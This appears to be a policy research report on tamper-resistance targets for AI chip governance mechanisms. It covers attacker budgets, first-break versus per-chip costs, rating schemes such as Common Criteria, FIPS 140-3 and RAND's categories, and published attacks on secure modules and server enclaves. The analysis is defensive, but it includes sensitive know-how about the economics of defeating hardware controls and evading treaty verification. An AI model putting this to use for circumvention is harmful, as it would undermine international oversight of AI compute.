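Even states that stay in an agreement may limit what inspectors can see. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 of the states under IAEA safeguards that year had both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol, which gives the agency access to more information and locations. The agency concluded that all nuclear material in 75 of them remained in peaceful use. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material.

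Inspectors verifying an AI agreement would have the same problem with undeclared sites. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* acknowledges that verification at selected data centres can't rule out forbidden training elsewhere, including at secret facilities. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a state trying to avoid detection will choose the kind of violation least likely to be caught. If inspectors had a 95% chance of detecting altered chips but only a 40% chance of finding a secret data centre, the state would build the data centre, and better seals on its declared chips would make no difference.

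## Whether a target should count one broken chip or a whole fleet

Random inspections would probably miss ten altered chips, which may be enough for some attacks but too few for others. A target that gives an attacker's budget therefore also has to specify how many broken chips count as a failure, and many proposals for AI chips do not specify this number.

### How many chips an attacker needs

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that stealing sensitive data might take only one compromised device, while escaping a licensing scheme might take thousands or millions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes cases between these extremes. Breaking rules on AI development takes a large number of compromised chips. A few are enough to break a rule about running a model or fine-tuning it (training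 it further for a particular purpose), though doing so on a large scale takes more.

The case for counting a single broken chip is clearest when the goal is to protect model weights. A flexHEG device could encrypt a model so that only approved devices can decrypt it. An attacker who broke into one approved device could then copy the weights without breaking into any others.

The damage from a stolen signing key depends on what the key signs. A key unique to one chip lets the thief forge statements from that chip only. If many chips share a key, or one device holds the key that authorises every licence, a single theft can defeat the whole scheme.

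### The first chip and the rest

If *F* is again the first-break cost and *K* the per-chip cost, including any chips ruined along the way, breaking *N* chips costs about

*F* + *N* × *K*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that defeating a design has a one-time cost of $200 million plus $2,000 for each chip. Breaking 100,000 chips then costs $400 million, or $4,000 per chip. Breaking 1,000 costs $202 million, or $202,000 per chip. Either figure could accurately be called the per-chip cost of defeating the design.

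Suppose the target is to withstand a state with $300 million to spend. If one broken chip counts as a failure, the design fails, because the state can break its first chip for about $200 million. If failure means losing control of 100,000 chips, the design passes, because the state runs out of money after breaking 50,000. So the same chip could be secure enough to enforce licences across a large fleet but not to protect one valuable model.

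The table compares this chip (design A) with another invented one that is much cheaper to break once but more expensive to break repeatedly.

| Chips broken | Design A: $200 million, then $2,000 per chip | Design B: $2 million, then $20,000 per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 million | $2 million |
| 1,000 | $202 million | $22 million |
| 100,000 | $400 million | $2 billion |

Design A is stronger against adversaries who need fewer than 11,000 chips, and design B against those who need more. A government that asked engineers for the "more secure" chip would therefore have to specify which of these adversaries it wanted to stop.

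The number of chips an attacker needs will also change. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how the cost of reproducing an AI capability falls after someone has demonstrated it, as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. If a forbidden project needed 10,000 chips instead of 100,000, the cost of defeating design A would fall from $400 million to $220 million, and the cost for design B from $2 billion to about $200 million. Designs that rely on a high per-chip cost therefore lose much more of their strength as AI becomes cheaper to develop.

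A larger fleet can weaken protection against smugglers. If an unlocked chip is worth $15,000 more than its price, as in the earlier smuggling example, attacking design A is profitable only for smugglers who want more than about 15,400 chips. Attacking design B is never profitable, because unlocking each chip costs more than the smuggler gains from it. A target for export controls should therefore focus on the per-chip cost of an attack.

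### What changes the two costs

If chips share secrets, the per-chip cost of an attack can fall close to zero. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* therefore recommends that any secrets stored on a chip be unique to that chip, so that reading one security block doesn't unlock many others. A weakness inserted at the factory has much the same effect as a shared secret, because it spreads to every chip in the production run. *International Security Applications* suggests giving each customer a random selection of devices, so that an attacker who compromised one batch could not count on buying it. This leaves both costs unchanged but limits how many compromised chips the attacker gets.

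Attacks on firmware are also cheap to repeat, but the attacker has to pay to find a new flaw whenever an update closes the old one. If each flaw costs $5 million to find and a compulsory update closes one every three months, keeping the attack working costs $20 million a year. This assumes that updates reach the compromised chips, which they may not if the attack also disables the check for updates.

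Treaties create a further problem, because several states may have to sign each update before chips will accept it. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that secretly finds a flaw affecting a very large number of devices, then refuses to sign any changes and remains the only one free of the rules. Petrie and Aarne would let different kinds of update require approval from different parties. A treaty could then require fewer signatures for security fixes, but a few states could more easily slip in a harmful update.

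Failed attempts that destroy chips mainly raise the per-chip cost. In *Embedded Off-Switches*, Petrie suggests placing security circuits right beside the circuits that a chip needs to work, so that editing one risks ruining the other. Researchers will also ruin chips while developing the attack, but this may add little to the first-break cost. Losing 500 chips at $30,000 each would account for $15 million of the $200 million in the example.

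Scarce equipment and staff can limit an attacker who has plenty of money. Petrie and Aarne write that whether a hardware attack can scale depends on factors including its cost, its success rate, the time each modification takes and the availability of equipment. If altering a chip occupied a specialised machine for a day, a state with ten machines would need about 27 years to alter 100,000 chips. The state could buy more machines, but perhaps not quickly if few companies made them.

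These limits are relevant to Ansari's claim that physical attacks by states "do not scale", which Ansari makes without giving a per-chip cost. Buying 100,000 chips might cost $3 billion, so tampering at $2,000 per chip would add only about 7%, which a determined state could easily afford. The claim is much more convincing if altering each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, or if the necessary equipment is very hard to get.

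### Why secrecy limits scale

Petrie and Aarne expect that once a state had found a hardware flaw and no longer cared whether its tampering was discovered, it could set up systematic procedures for disabling the protection on many chips. It could train technicians, order equipment in bulk and write off thousands of ruined chips. The cost per chip would probably fall with practice.

An attacker who needs to stay hidden can ruin far fewer chips than one who doesn't. *International Security Applications* proposes that devices log when they are switched off, that owners explain the gaps to inspectors, and that failed devices go to a trusted facility for destruction. If half of all attempts ruin the chip, an owner who wants 1,000 altered chips must also account for 1,000 ruined ones. In a fleet of 100,000 where 1% of chips normally fail each year, that would double the usual number of failures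 for a year.

The need for secrecy restricts firmware attacks much less than physical ones. Firmware attacks needn't ruin any chips, and Petrie and Aarne note that a company exploiting a firmware flaw may be able to deny doing so deliberately. If a design has such flaws, even a covert attacker might compromise a whole fleet.

A state could also develop a physical attack secretly on a few chips, then openly break the agreement and use the attack on the rest. By then it would already have paid the first-break cost, so only the cost and speed of altering each chip would limit it.

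### Whether a target must cover an open breach

People who want chips to withstand open tampering argue that other forms of enforcement may fail. Petrie and colleagues want chips to enforce rules on terrorist groups that are indifferent to punishment and on states powerful enough to resist it. The original memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), and the interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), argue that punishment may also come too late.

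Speed is another reason. If chips only report what they are doing, each state keeps a large stock of unrestricted chips that it can use for forbidden work on the day it leaves the agreement. *International Security Applications* warns that the agreement could then collapse into a very rapid and dangerous race. If the chips enforce the rules themselves, a state that wants to leave must first break them or make new ones, which gives other states time to react.

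The reply is that other states can see an open breach and respond with penalties or by dropping their own restrictions. Aarne and Petrie think this favours chips that only report over chips that enforce the rules. If the chips only report, the first state to leave the agreement gains little, because the other can resume its own development at once. With chips that enforce the rules, a state that has secretly prepared an attack can free its own chips while its rival's stay locked.

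Aarne and Petrie suggest that rapid detection would keep the first cheater's chance of winning the race close to 50%. With the other example values in their game-theoretic model, described earlier, cheating is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 1.5 ≈ 0.68, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement. If its rivals' locked chips raised the cheater's chance of winning to 90%, cheating would be worth about 1.2. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, if it dealt with the risks that led states to sign it.

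They make an exception for violations so dangerous that even a short one could cause a catastrophe or give a state a decisive advantage. They think that if verification were almost immediate, such a violation might have to succeed within hours, which they did not find particularly plausible in April 2025. But detecting a breach within hours would not by itself stop it. Sanctions could take months, and a rival that responded by restarting its own forbidden training would not contain the dangerous model and may produce a second one.

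The reply is therefore strongest when the main worry is losing a race, and weaker when the forbidden model is itself the danger. The target should then cover open breach, but the chips only need to delay the state long enough for others to respond effectively.

A target could express this as the number of chips a state can free each day. As cited earlier, Parshall estimates that a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would take 20,000 H100s about two years, or roughly 14.6 million chip-days. If a state frees *r* chips a day and puts each to work immediately, it will have used about *r* × *t*<sup>2</sup>/2 chip-days after *t* days. At 1,000 chips a day, it would finish the run in about 170 days. At 100 a day, it would take about 540. If other states needed a year to organise an effective response, they would be too late in the first case but not the second.

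A firmware attack that freed 240,000 chips at once would let the state finish in two months. Even a very strong enclosure does little to stop an open breach if the firmware inside it has a flaw that works on every chip.

### What the proposals ask for

The table shows which cost each proposal's wording refers to.

| Proposal | What it asks for | Cost it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, the memo | No way past the check that leaves the device working | One chip, so mainly the first-break cost |
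| Petrie and colleagues, interim report | Robustness to states or, failing that, a high cost per device | Undecided for the main aim, per-chip cost for the fallback |
| Petrie and colleagues, 2025 overview | Enclosures that resist highly motivated states | Undecided |
| Petrie and Aarne | Circumvention that costs more than it gains for most actors | Total cost, with the number of chips depending on the attacker's goal |
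| Survival and Flourishing Fund call | An expensive and unreliable operation on every chip | Per-chip cost |
| Petrie's firmware licensing | Priority for stopping cheap attacks that scale | Per-chip cost |
| *Embedded Off-Switches* | No unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips by a $1 billion project | Total cost for a fleet |
| Ansari | Circumvention that costs more than compliance, except for states, whose tampering must be detectable | Total cost for an unstated number of chips, and no cost for states |
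| CNAS | Protection suited to each of three contexts | Undecided |
| O'Gara and colleagues | Robustness to well-resourced actors, potentially including states | Undecided |

The wording of the Chip Security Act, the Institute for Progress proposal and Longview's funding call also leaves unclear whether a target counts one broken chip or a whole fleet. Of all these, only *Embedded Off-Switches* gives both a budget and a number of chips, which an engineer would need to start working out whether a design passes.

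The undecided proposals mostly cover several mechanisms, and no single number of chips would suit them all. For offline licensing, the most useful facts would be the per-chip cost and the value of an unlocked chip. For limits on cluster size, engineers need to know how many altered chips it takes to join permitted clusters into a forbidden one. If that number is small, the first-break cost matters most, as it does for protecting model weights. For workload verification, engineers need to know how many chips would have to give false reports to hide a forbidden training run. A treaty that relies on chips for enforcement also requires an estimate of how many chips a state could free each day and how soon others could respond.

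Paying experts to attack a design could provide some of these figures, but a test that ends with the first success measures only the first-break cost. To estimate the per-chip cost, the same team would have to repeat the attack on perhaps 20 more chips and record the hours spent, the equipment used and the number of chips ruined.

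## Whether existing rating schemes could turn the targets into numbers

Banks, governments and smart-card makers have spent decades rating how hard devices are to break. If one of their schemes suited AI chips, a government could replace a phrase such as "state-level" with a grade that laboratories already know how to test. Common Criteria rates products by the effort an attack needs, while FIPS 140-3 rates them by checking for protective features. Other schemes, including one from RAND, rate attackers by their resources.

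### Common Criteria: points for effort

Common Criteria is an international framework under which approved laboratories test product security. A laboratory looks for the easiest attack that works and gives it points for difficulty, so a higher score means a stronger product. The European rules for smart cards are in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The 2025 version is a draft pending adoption by the European Commission.

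The score has five main factors:

- how long the attack takes
- how expert the attacker must be
- how closely the maker guards the design information that the attacker needs
- how many devices the attacker needs, including any that the attack destroys
- what equipment the attacker needs

A sixth factor adds points if the testers used special samples that a real attacker would struggle to get, such as devices with some protections switched off.

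The laboratory scores the attack twice. "Identification" covers finding the attack and proving it works. "Exploitation" covers repeating it on another device, assuming a different attacker has full written instructions. The two scores roughly correspond to the first-break cost and the per-chip cost. The laboratory adds them, and the total determines the rating. The table also shows the corresponding assurance levels, which appear on certificates.

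| Total points | Resists attackers with this attack potential | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating | None |
| 16–20 | Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 31 or more | High | AVA_VAN.5 |

High is the top rating, although the five main factors alone can add up to more than 60 points. The scales for the individual factors also have low upper limits. The longest time band is "more than four months", and laboratories can use it only if their results justify the extrapolation. An attack that would take longer still can count as "not practical", which automatically gives the product a High rating. ENISA suggests three to five years as a general cut-off, but prefers to decide case by case.

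### Two enclosures with the same score

Adding the two scores hides the difference that matters most for many chip mechanisms. The table shows scores for two hypothetical AI chip enclosures, with points in brackets.

| Factor | Enclosure X, finding the attack | Enclosure X, repeating it | Enclosure Y, finding the attack | Enclosure Y, repeating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Over four months (6) | Under an hour (0) | Over a month (5) | Over a month (8) |
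| Expertise | Experts in several fields (7) | Proficient (2) | Expert (5) | Expert (4) |
| Design information | Critical (6) | None (0) | Public (0) | Public (0) |
| Devices needed | Over 100 (3) | Under 10 (0) | 30 to 99 (2) | 10 to 29 (2) |
| Equipment | Several bespoke machines (7) | Standard (2) | Specialised (3) | Specialised (4) |
| Subtotal | 29 | 4 | 15 | 18 |

Both enclosures score 33 and earn a High rating. But suppose a smuggler wants to unlock 10,000 chips using an attack someone else found. With enclosure X, this takes less than 10,000 hours, or about five years of work for one technician. With enclosure Y, it takes more than 800 years of expert work and uses up at least 100,000 chips. A buyer who saw only the rating could not tell the enclosures apart, even though Y would be excellent for offline licensing and X nearly useless.

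The score can't be converted into one sum of money either, because the categories are so broad. Finding the attack on enclosure X might take three experts five months, 101 chips at $30,000 each and two machines at $250,000 each. With salaries of $200,000 a year, that comes to about $3.8 million. It might instead take 100 experts two years, 1,900 chips and $20 million of machines, for a total of about $117 million. Both cases get the same points, since the expertise factor counts fields of knowledge and not people, even though the second also takes nearly five times as long. Neither sum includes the cost of getting the secret design information.

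Equipment prices are also a poor guide to the cost of an attack. ENISA generally classes equipment as standard up to €10,000, specialised up to €200,000 and bespoke above that, but warns that these are purchase prices, not attack costs. An attacker may be able to rent the equipment instead. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* puts the rent for a focused ion beam workstation, a machine for examining and editing chips, at about $100 an hour. ENISA lists high-end versions of this workstation as bespoke, though it lets evaluators reconsider when equipment can be rented.

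Another problem is that part of the score depends on the design staying secret. Enclosure X gets 6 of its 33 points because the attacker needs closely guarded design information. If that information leaked, the score would fall to 27 and the rating to Moderate, even though the enclosure itself had not changed. The flexHEG designers want to publish their designs so that rival states can check them, and published designs would not earn these points. A treaty target should therefore cover attackers who already know the design.

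### Rules made for cheap cards

Some of the cut-offs make sense for smart cards but not for AI chips. An attack counts as not practical if finding it takes 2,000 devices or more, or if repeating it takes 500 or more, and both limits are lower for products made in small numbers. At $30,000 each, 2,000 chips would cost $60 million. A state that badly wanted to break a treaty might well pay that, but the enclosure would still get a High rating.

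A state could also put far more effort into an attack than evaluators put into testing. ENISA expects testing a new chip from scratch at the highest assurance level to take about three person-months. Evaluators can estimate how long an attack would take beyond the time they spend on it, but they can't score an attack that nobody in the industry has thought of. They also often estimate the exploitation score, the half of the score that most needs measuring for export controls, without repeating the full attack.

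None of the targets in the chip governance proposals described so far is a Common Criteria score. This is a missed opportunity in one respect, because evaluators must separately estimate the time, staff, equipment and ruined devices an attack would require before converting them to points, and those estimates would be more useful to a treaty negotiator or export official than the total.

### FIPS 140-3: required features

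Proposals for AI chips refer more often to FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, which are devices that store keys and use them to encrypt or sign data. The current version, FIPS 140-3, came into force in 2019 and takes most of its content from two international standards. It has four levels, and the physical requirements become stricter at each one:

- **Level 1** requires ordinary production-quality components.
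- **Level 2** adds coatings or seals that show signs of tampering.
- **Level 3** adds a stronger enclosure, and the module must erase its keys if someone opens a cover or door.
- **Level 4** requires a protective envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases the keys. The module must also protect itself against abnormal voltages and temperatures.

Level 4 is the closest match to the enclosures that flexHEG would need, because an owner with a private laboratory could break into an enclosure without using its door. It is also much more demanding than Level 3. According to *Tamper Resistance*, experts could often easily attack devices certified to Level 3. IBM engineers had proposed six levels. The US government adopted the first three unchanged, dropped the fourth and fifth, and made the sixth its Level 4. Many of the better commercial products were then designed for an unofficial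 "level 3.5".

FIPS has no level between 3 and 4, which would be awkward for chip governance because defending against a company that tampers covertly might require something in between. It also has no level above 4 for defending against a state that tampers openly.

The bigger limitation is that FIPS doesn't measure how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat a module's protections. A laboratory checks that the required features are present and respond as they should, and the module passes or fails. An enclosure that would cost $100,000 to defeat and one that would cost $10 million could both pass at Level 4 if they had the right sensors and erased their keys in every required test.

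Tests for specific features are easier to repeat than judgements about an attacker's skill, so two laboratories are more likely to agree. Manufacturers also know in advance what they have to build. But a treaty that required only "FIPS Level 4" would specify a kind of enclosure without setting how strong it must be. The flexHEG requirement for resistance to invasive attacks also leaves the required strength undefined.

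The FIPS standard is also designed to protect secrets, while a governance mechanism has to control what the chip does. Erasing the keys when someone tampers with a device protects a bank from a thief who wants the keys. But a chip's owner may only want the chip to run, and erasing the keys won't prevent that if the chip can run without them. O'Gara and colleagues suggest erasing a key that the processor needs to start, which would disable the chip at least until someone restored the key.

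Firmware is another weak point. *Tamper Resistance* lists criticisms of the older FIPS standard, including that it did not cover some common software flaws and was generally aimed at outdated technology.

O'Gara and colleagues cite FIPS Levels 3 and 4 as a model for standards that AI hardware could have to meet. They suggest extending the standards to cover side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as power use, and the special requirements of high-performance chips. They also suggest regular audits against "FIPS-inspired standards tailored to AI hardware". CNAS likewise treats FIPS 140-3 as something for NIST to build on. Neither source uses a FIPS level to work out how much resistance a particular mechanism needs.

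### From IBM's three classes to RAND's five

Rating the attacker avoids some of these problems, because an attacker's budget can be compared directly with the cost of an attack. IBM proposed an early version in 1991, when it launched a security module for banks. *Tamper Resistance* describes IBM's three classes of attacker. "Clever outsiders" might lack knowledge of the system and have only moderately sophisticated equipment, "knowledgeable insiders" had specialised training and often advanced tools, and "funded organizations" could assemble teams of specialists with the best tools available.

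IBM's attacker classes don't specify budgets, and the boundaries between them have blurred. Clever outsiders can now rent equipment that only funded organisations used to have. The top class, "funded organizations", includes university teams and commercial competitors as well as national laboratories, so a device described as resisting that class might be safe from a university but not from a state.

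*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides the kind of numbers these targets lack, but for a related problem, the theft of AI models from the companies that develop them. It sorts attacks into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5. The table gives the upper end of each category.

| Category | Typical attacker | Staff | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | 1 person | Several days | $1,000 |
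| OC2 | Professional hacker acting opportunistically | 1 person | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | 10 people | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state hackers on a standard operation | 100 people | 1 year | $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people | Years | $1 billion |

Insiders are in OC3 because they already have access, even though they may have far less money than a syndicate. Each of the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, is the security needed to withstand the OC category with the same number.

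These figures come much closer to a complete target than IBM's classes do. They could also supply the budgets and durations that Petrie and Aarne don't give alongside their team sizes. The "hundreds" of specialists for a state acting covertly fall between OC4 and OC5, and the "thousands" for a state acting overtly are at or above OC5.

### How RAND arrived at its numbers

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials, security staff at AI companies and specialists in insider threats. It developed the categories in consultation with experts and describes them as thresholds on a continuum. The budgets rise in round steps from $1,000 to $1 billion, which suggests they are informed order-of-magnitude estimates rather than measurements of what past operations cost.

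The next step was to list 38 ways of stealing a model and rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each was for each category. If an attack scored above 1 for a category, the matching security level generally had to include a defence against it. Further rounds of expert comment then adjusted the levels.

Only one of the 38 attack methods is breaking through physical hardware security, so the study was not mainly about chips. The experts agreed much less about attackers at OC4 and OC5 than about weaker ones, and less about physical access than about ordinary hacking. A state's physical attack on a chip falls into both of the areas where they agreed least.

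In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended the scheme to the theft of research ideas. They ran a workshop with 20 experts in May 2025 and identified 44 methods of attack, but reproduced the five categories unchanged, so the budgets and staff numbers still date from 2024. The age of these figures may matter most for small groups. A proposal for a national sprint towards SL5, published by IFP, warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. Ten people with capable AI agents might now do some work that needed many more people in 2024.

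### Applying the categories to chips

An attacker's budget, together with the cost of the first break and the cost of each chip after that, gives the number of chips the attacker could unlock. Of the two invented designs from the discussion of fleets, design A costs $200 million to break once and then $2,000 per chip, while design B costs $2 million and then $20,000 per chip. An OC4 operation with $10 million could not break design A but could unlock 400 chips of design B. An OC5 operation with $1 billion could unlock 400,000 chips of design A or about 50,000 of design B. If the limit were 20,000 altered chips, as in the earlier treaty example, both designs would withstand OC4 and fail against OC5.

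But the calculation can be badly wrong for states. RAND warns against judging an attack's feasibility by its full cost, because states reuse tools and infrastructure, so one more attack can cost far less than starting from nothing. Suppose $195 million of design A's first-break cost is for a laboratory that the state already owns. The first break then costs the state only $5 million more, and an OC4 budget covers another 2,500 chips. A target that gives a budget should therefore specify what the attacker is assumed to own already.

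The budgets seem to assume a lot of existing infrastructure. OC4's $10 million for 100 people working for a year is $100,000 per person, which would barely cover experienced specialists' salaries, let alone a chip laboratory.

The budgets also jump from $10 million at OC4 to $1 billion at OC5, so the scale doesn't distinguish an attack that costs $20 million from one that costs $900 million. Engineers designing against OC5 would need to plan for the top of that range, even if the likely attacker was a company with $30 million. The OC1 and OC2 budgets wouldn't buy a single $30,000 chip, so those categories are relevant only to people who already have chips or can use a published attack.

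The security levels transfer less well than the attacker categories because each level is a set of measures for an organisation that wants to keep thieves out. For research ideas, the measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list at the top two levels include isolated facilities, government-standard vetting of staff and limits on researchers' travel. When the chip's owner is the attacker, the owner hires the guards and controls the building. A data centre could meet SL5 against foreign spies while its own staff were free to take chips apart.

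The rarity of OC5 operations is also less reassuring for chips than for AI companies. RAND describes these operations as rare even for the most advanced states, so a company might reasonably hope not to be among the few targets. But a state needs to find an attack on a widely used chip design only once, and it may give those chips top priority if it is considering breaking an AI treaty.

O'Gara and colleagues cite the 2024 report as evidence that AI developers are isolating their systems from outside networks, which chip mechanisms should allow for, but they don't use the report's categories to define "state-level". The target in *Embedded Off-Switches* uses the same $1 billion attacker budget as OC5, although its main attacker is a secret non-government project. The call published by IFP adopts SL5 as a target, but for the security of AI systems as a whole.

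### Why AI chips might need their own standard

Heat, size and the number of chips in a cluster are the main technical reasons for a new standard. O'Gara and colleagues point out that much hardware security research concerns low-power devices such as smart cards and microcontrollers. AI chips use hundreds of watts and combine several pieces of silicon in one package. A typical smart-card chip measures at most 25 square millimetres, according to *Tamper Resistance*, while an H100's main chip is about 800. So enclosures made for smart cards or bank security modules may not suit AI chips.

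Heat also makes it harder to detect tampering. A FIPS Level 4 module has to respond to abnormal temperatures, since extreme cold can help an attacker recover keys. But *Tamper Resistance* notes that a device that destroys itself when frozen can't be shipped reliably through normal distribution, because aircraft holds can reach −40°C. An AI chip would also risk false alarms from heat, because a failed cooling pump could look like an attack, and the sensors would have to tell the two apart within moments.

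A false-alarm rate that a bank could tolerate might be unacceptable in a large cluster. Suppose each enclosure has a 1% chance of a false alarm in a year. A bank with ten modules would expect one every ten years, but a data centre with 100,000 enclosed chips would expect about three a day. If each false alarm permanently disabled a $30,000 chip, the loss would be $30 million a year. Neither a FIPS level nor an attack potential score sets a limit on false alarms, so a highly rated enclosure could still be impossible to use.

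A standard for AI chips would also have to specify what the enclosure surrounds. O'Gara and colleagues consider enclosures for single devices, servers and whole racks. A larger enclosure could be easier to cool and would need fewer sensors per chip, but one successful break-in would expose more chips. If breaking into an enclosure around a rack of 72 chips cost $100,000, an attacker would pay only about $1,400 per chip. Technicians would also have to open the enclosure whenever any of the 72 chips needed repair.

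Distrust between rival states is a political reason to create a new rating scheme. Laboratories licensed by the US government carry out FIPS certification, and critics cited in *Tamper Resistance* pointed out that the standard had included a random-number generator known to contain a backdoor for the US National Security Agency. China would have good reason to refuse a treaty that relied on American certification, and the United States would presumably refuse one that relied on Chinese certification.

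### The case for adapting an old one

Writing a new standard could take too long. The US government consulted for about a decade on whether to replace its own FIPS requirements with an existing international standard. AI chips stay in service for about three years, so several generations could be retired before a new standard was ready. Existing schemes also have laboratories, trained evaluators and procedures for settling disputes. Under the ENISA rules, for example, the developer can challenge a score, and the certification body decides if the parties can't agree.

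Industry experts, laboratories and certification bodies adapted the smart-card rules from the general Common Criteria method by replacing its scoring tables and adding the split between identification and exploitation. They revise the rules as attacks improve and equipment becomes cheaper. A similar group could write tables for AI chips without inventing a new method.

CNAS wants NIST to draw on both FIPS 140-3 and work by the Open Compute Project, an industry group that includes almost every large chip and computing company. One of the group's programmes seeks to standardise security processes across data-centre equipment, and another, Caliptra, is an open specification for protecting chips at the hardware level. Chip companies would probably accept standards more easily if they had helped to write them, but these standards mostly assume that the equipment's owner wants it to be secure.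 The largest gap for NIST to fill is therefore likely to be requirements for resisting a hostile owner.

Common Criteria looks like the best scheme to adapt because it already rates the first attack separately from later ones. The main change would be to stop adding the two scores together. A certificate for an AI chip could instead give estimated ranges for the money, time and chips needed to find an attack and to repeat it, assuming that the attacker knows the design. Officials could compare those ranges with an attacker's budget, using categories like RAND's but with smaller gaps between them. FIPS-style requirements would still be useful as a minimum, since they are quick to check. The adapted scheme would also add limits on false alarms and rules for cooling, repairs and larger enclosures.

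Testing would be more expensive than it is for smart cards, mainly because AI chips are expensive. Three person-months of work costs about $50,000 at a salary of $200,000 a year, but 100 sample chips at $30,000 each would cost $3 million. That is still small compared with the revenue from a successful AI chip, so a manufacturer could afford it if certification opened up a valuable market.

How strict the standard is will depend partly on who enforces it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven American security regimes, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, to see what might work for AI developers. It concluded that government-enforced rules could set the highest standard but would burden industry the most. Voluntary certification led by industry would be less burdensome and could benefit from companies'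 expertise, but might have weaker requirements to attract more companies. The same trade-off would probably apply to chipmakers, who would have little reason to volunteer for a test that could show their chips were cheap to break.

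## What testing has shown about which targets can be reached

A government can decide how much tamper resistance it needs before any testing, but it can't know whether a design meets that target until skilled people have tried to break it. Writers disagree about how much testing should happen before governments start relying on the chips. Most of the public evidence comes from bank security modules and server processors, and it only partly applies to AI chips.

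### The record of the best enclosures

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the top FIPS 140 rating, Level 4, made by IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of any current model. One IBM device at this level, the 4770, is a plug-in card that stores and uses keys. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) rates it under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard, and expires on 21 September 2026. The certificate marks "mitigation of other attacks" as not applicable, so the rating probably covers only the attacks in the standard's tests.

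The best public evidence comes from the IBM 4758, an older device that was the first commercial product to reach the top level. According to *Tamper Resistance*, Anderson and his students worked hard to break it between 2000 and 2005 but never found a way through the hardware. Anderson concludes that the best modules in banking and government withstand all known types of physical attack.

The 4758's keys were extracted through a flaw in IBM's banking software, for which IBM released a fix in February 2002. The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* describes how a dishonest insider at a bank could obtain the keys with about 20 minutes' access, a $995 circuit board and two days of computing. Anderson reports that the known attacks on other high-end modules also exploited flaws in logic, not in physical protection. A target that covers only the enclosure can therefore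 be misleading, because an attacker will choose the easiest method.

The lack of public breaks is weak evidence that the enclosures are secure. IBM and Private Machines publish little about their defences, which makes independent research harder, and a state that broke into an enclosure would have strong reasons to keep it secret. The public record is consistent with nobody being able to open these devices, but also with a few states being able to, which Petrie and Aarne think is likely.

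It is also possible that few people have had a good reason to try. When Anderson was a banker in 1986, a salesman assured him that smart cards must be secure because the machinery to make them cost $20 million. The cards had no capable, motivated opponents at the time. That changed when satellite television companies began using them to control who could watch, especially after *Star Trek* was encrypted in 1993 and many keen European students started looking for flaws. The same could happen to AI chips, because there is little to gain from breaking a governance mechanism until it blocks something valuable.

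The tested devices were also much easier to enclose than an AI chip such as Nvidia's B200, which draws up to 1,200 watts according to Petrie and Aarne. The success of the IBM cards shows that strong enclosures are possible for small electronics, but not for an AI chip running at full power.

### What chip makers say they protect against

Confidential computing is the closest thing to a governance mechanism that AI chips already have. Petrie and Aarne describe two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that were using it to produce credible records of how a model was trained. EQTY Lab signs those records with keys held in the server's main processor and graphics processor (GPU).

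Nvidia's protections have broadened with each generation. The H100 encrypts data moving between the main processor and the GPU, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) points out that it leaves the GPU's own memory and the fast links between GPUs unprotected. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes model weights and users' data as protected throughout their time on the system. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* makes similar claims for the newer Rubin chips.

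Nertney and Mandakolathur write in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025) that encrypting the connection between processors helps protect it from physical attack. But eavesdropping on a cable is much easier than altering a chip, and Petrie and Aarne noted in April 2025 that Nvidia did not claim to resist sophisticated physical tampering.

Nvidia's confidential mode also depends on a main processor from Intel or AMD, and both companies' security promises exclude physical attacks on the processor's memory connections. Intel repeated this position in October 2025 in *TEE.fail* (2025), its response to new research. Designs built on these processors tend to have the same gap. For example, *PAL*M* (2026), which proposes a way to prove facts about how a model was made or used, puts physical attacks on hardware out of scope.

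That exclusion is a serious problem for chip governance, where the operator may be the attacker.

### Cheap attacks on server processors

Recent research shows that physical attacks on these processors can be inexpensive. In 2025, KU Leuven announced that its researchers and colleagues at the University of Birmingham had used an attack called Battering RAM to extract sensitive information from protected cloud servers, with hardware costing less than €50. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue defeated the protections of an Intel server processor with the WireTap attack. Keysight (2025) puts the cost of the special hardware for Battering RAM and WireTap at $50 to $1,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) broke the protections of newer Intel and AMD server processors with equipment costing under $1,000. BadRAM, an earlier attack on AMD processors, needed only $10 of equipment,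 according to SecurityWeek.

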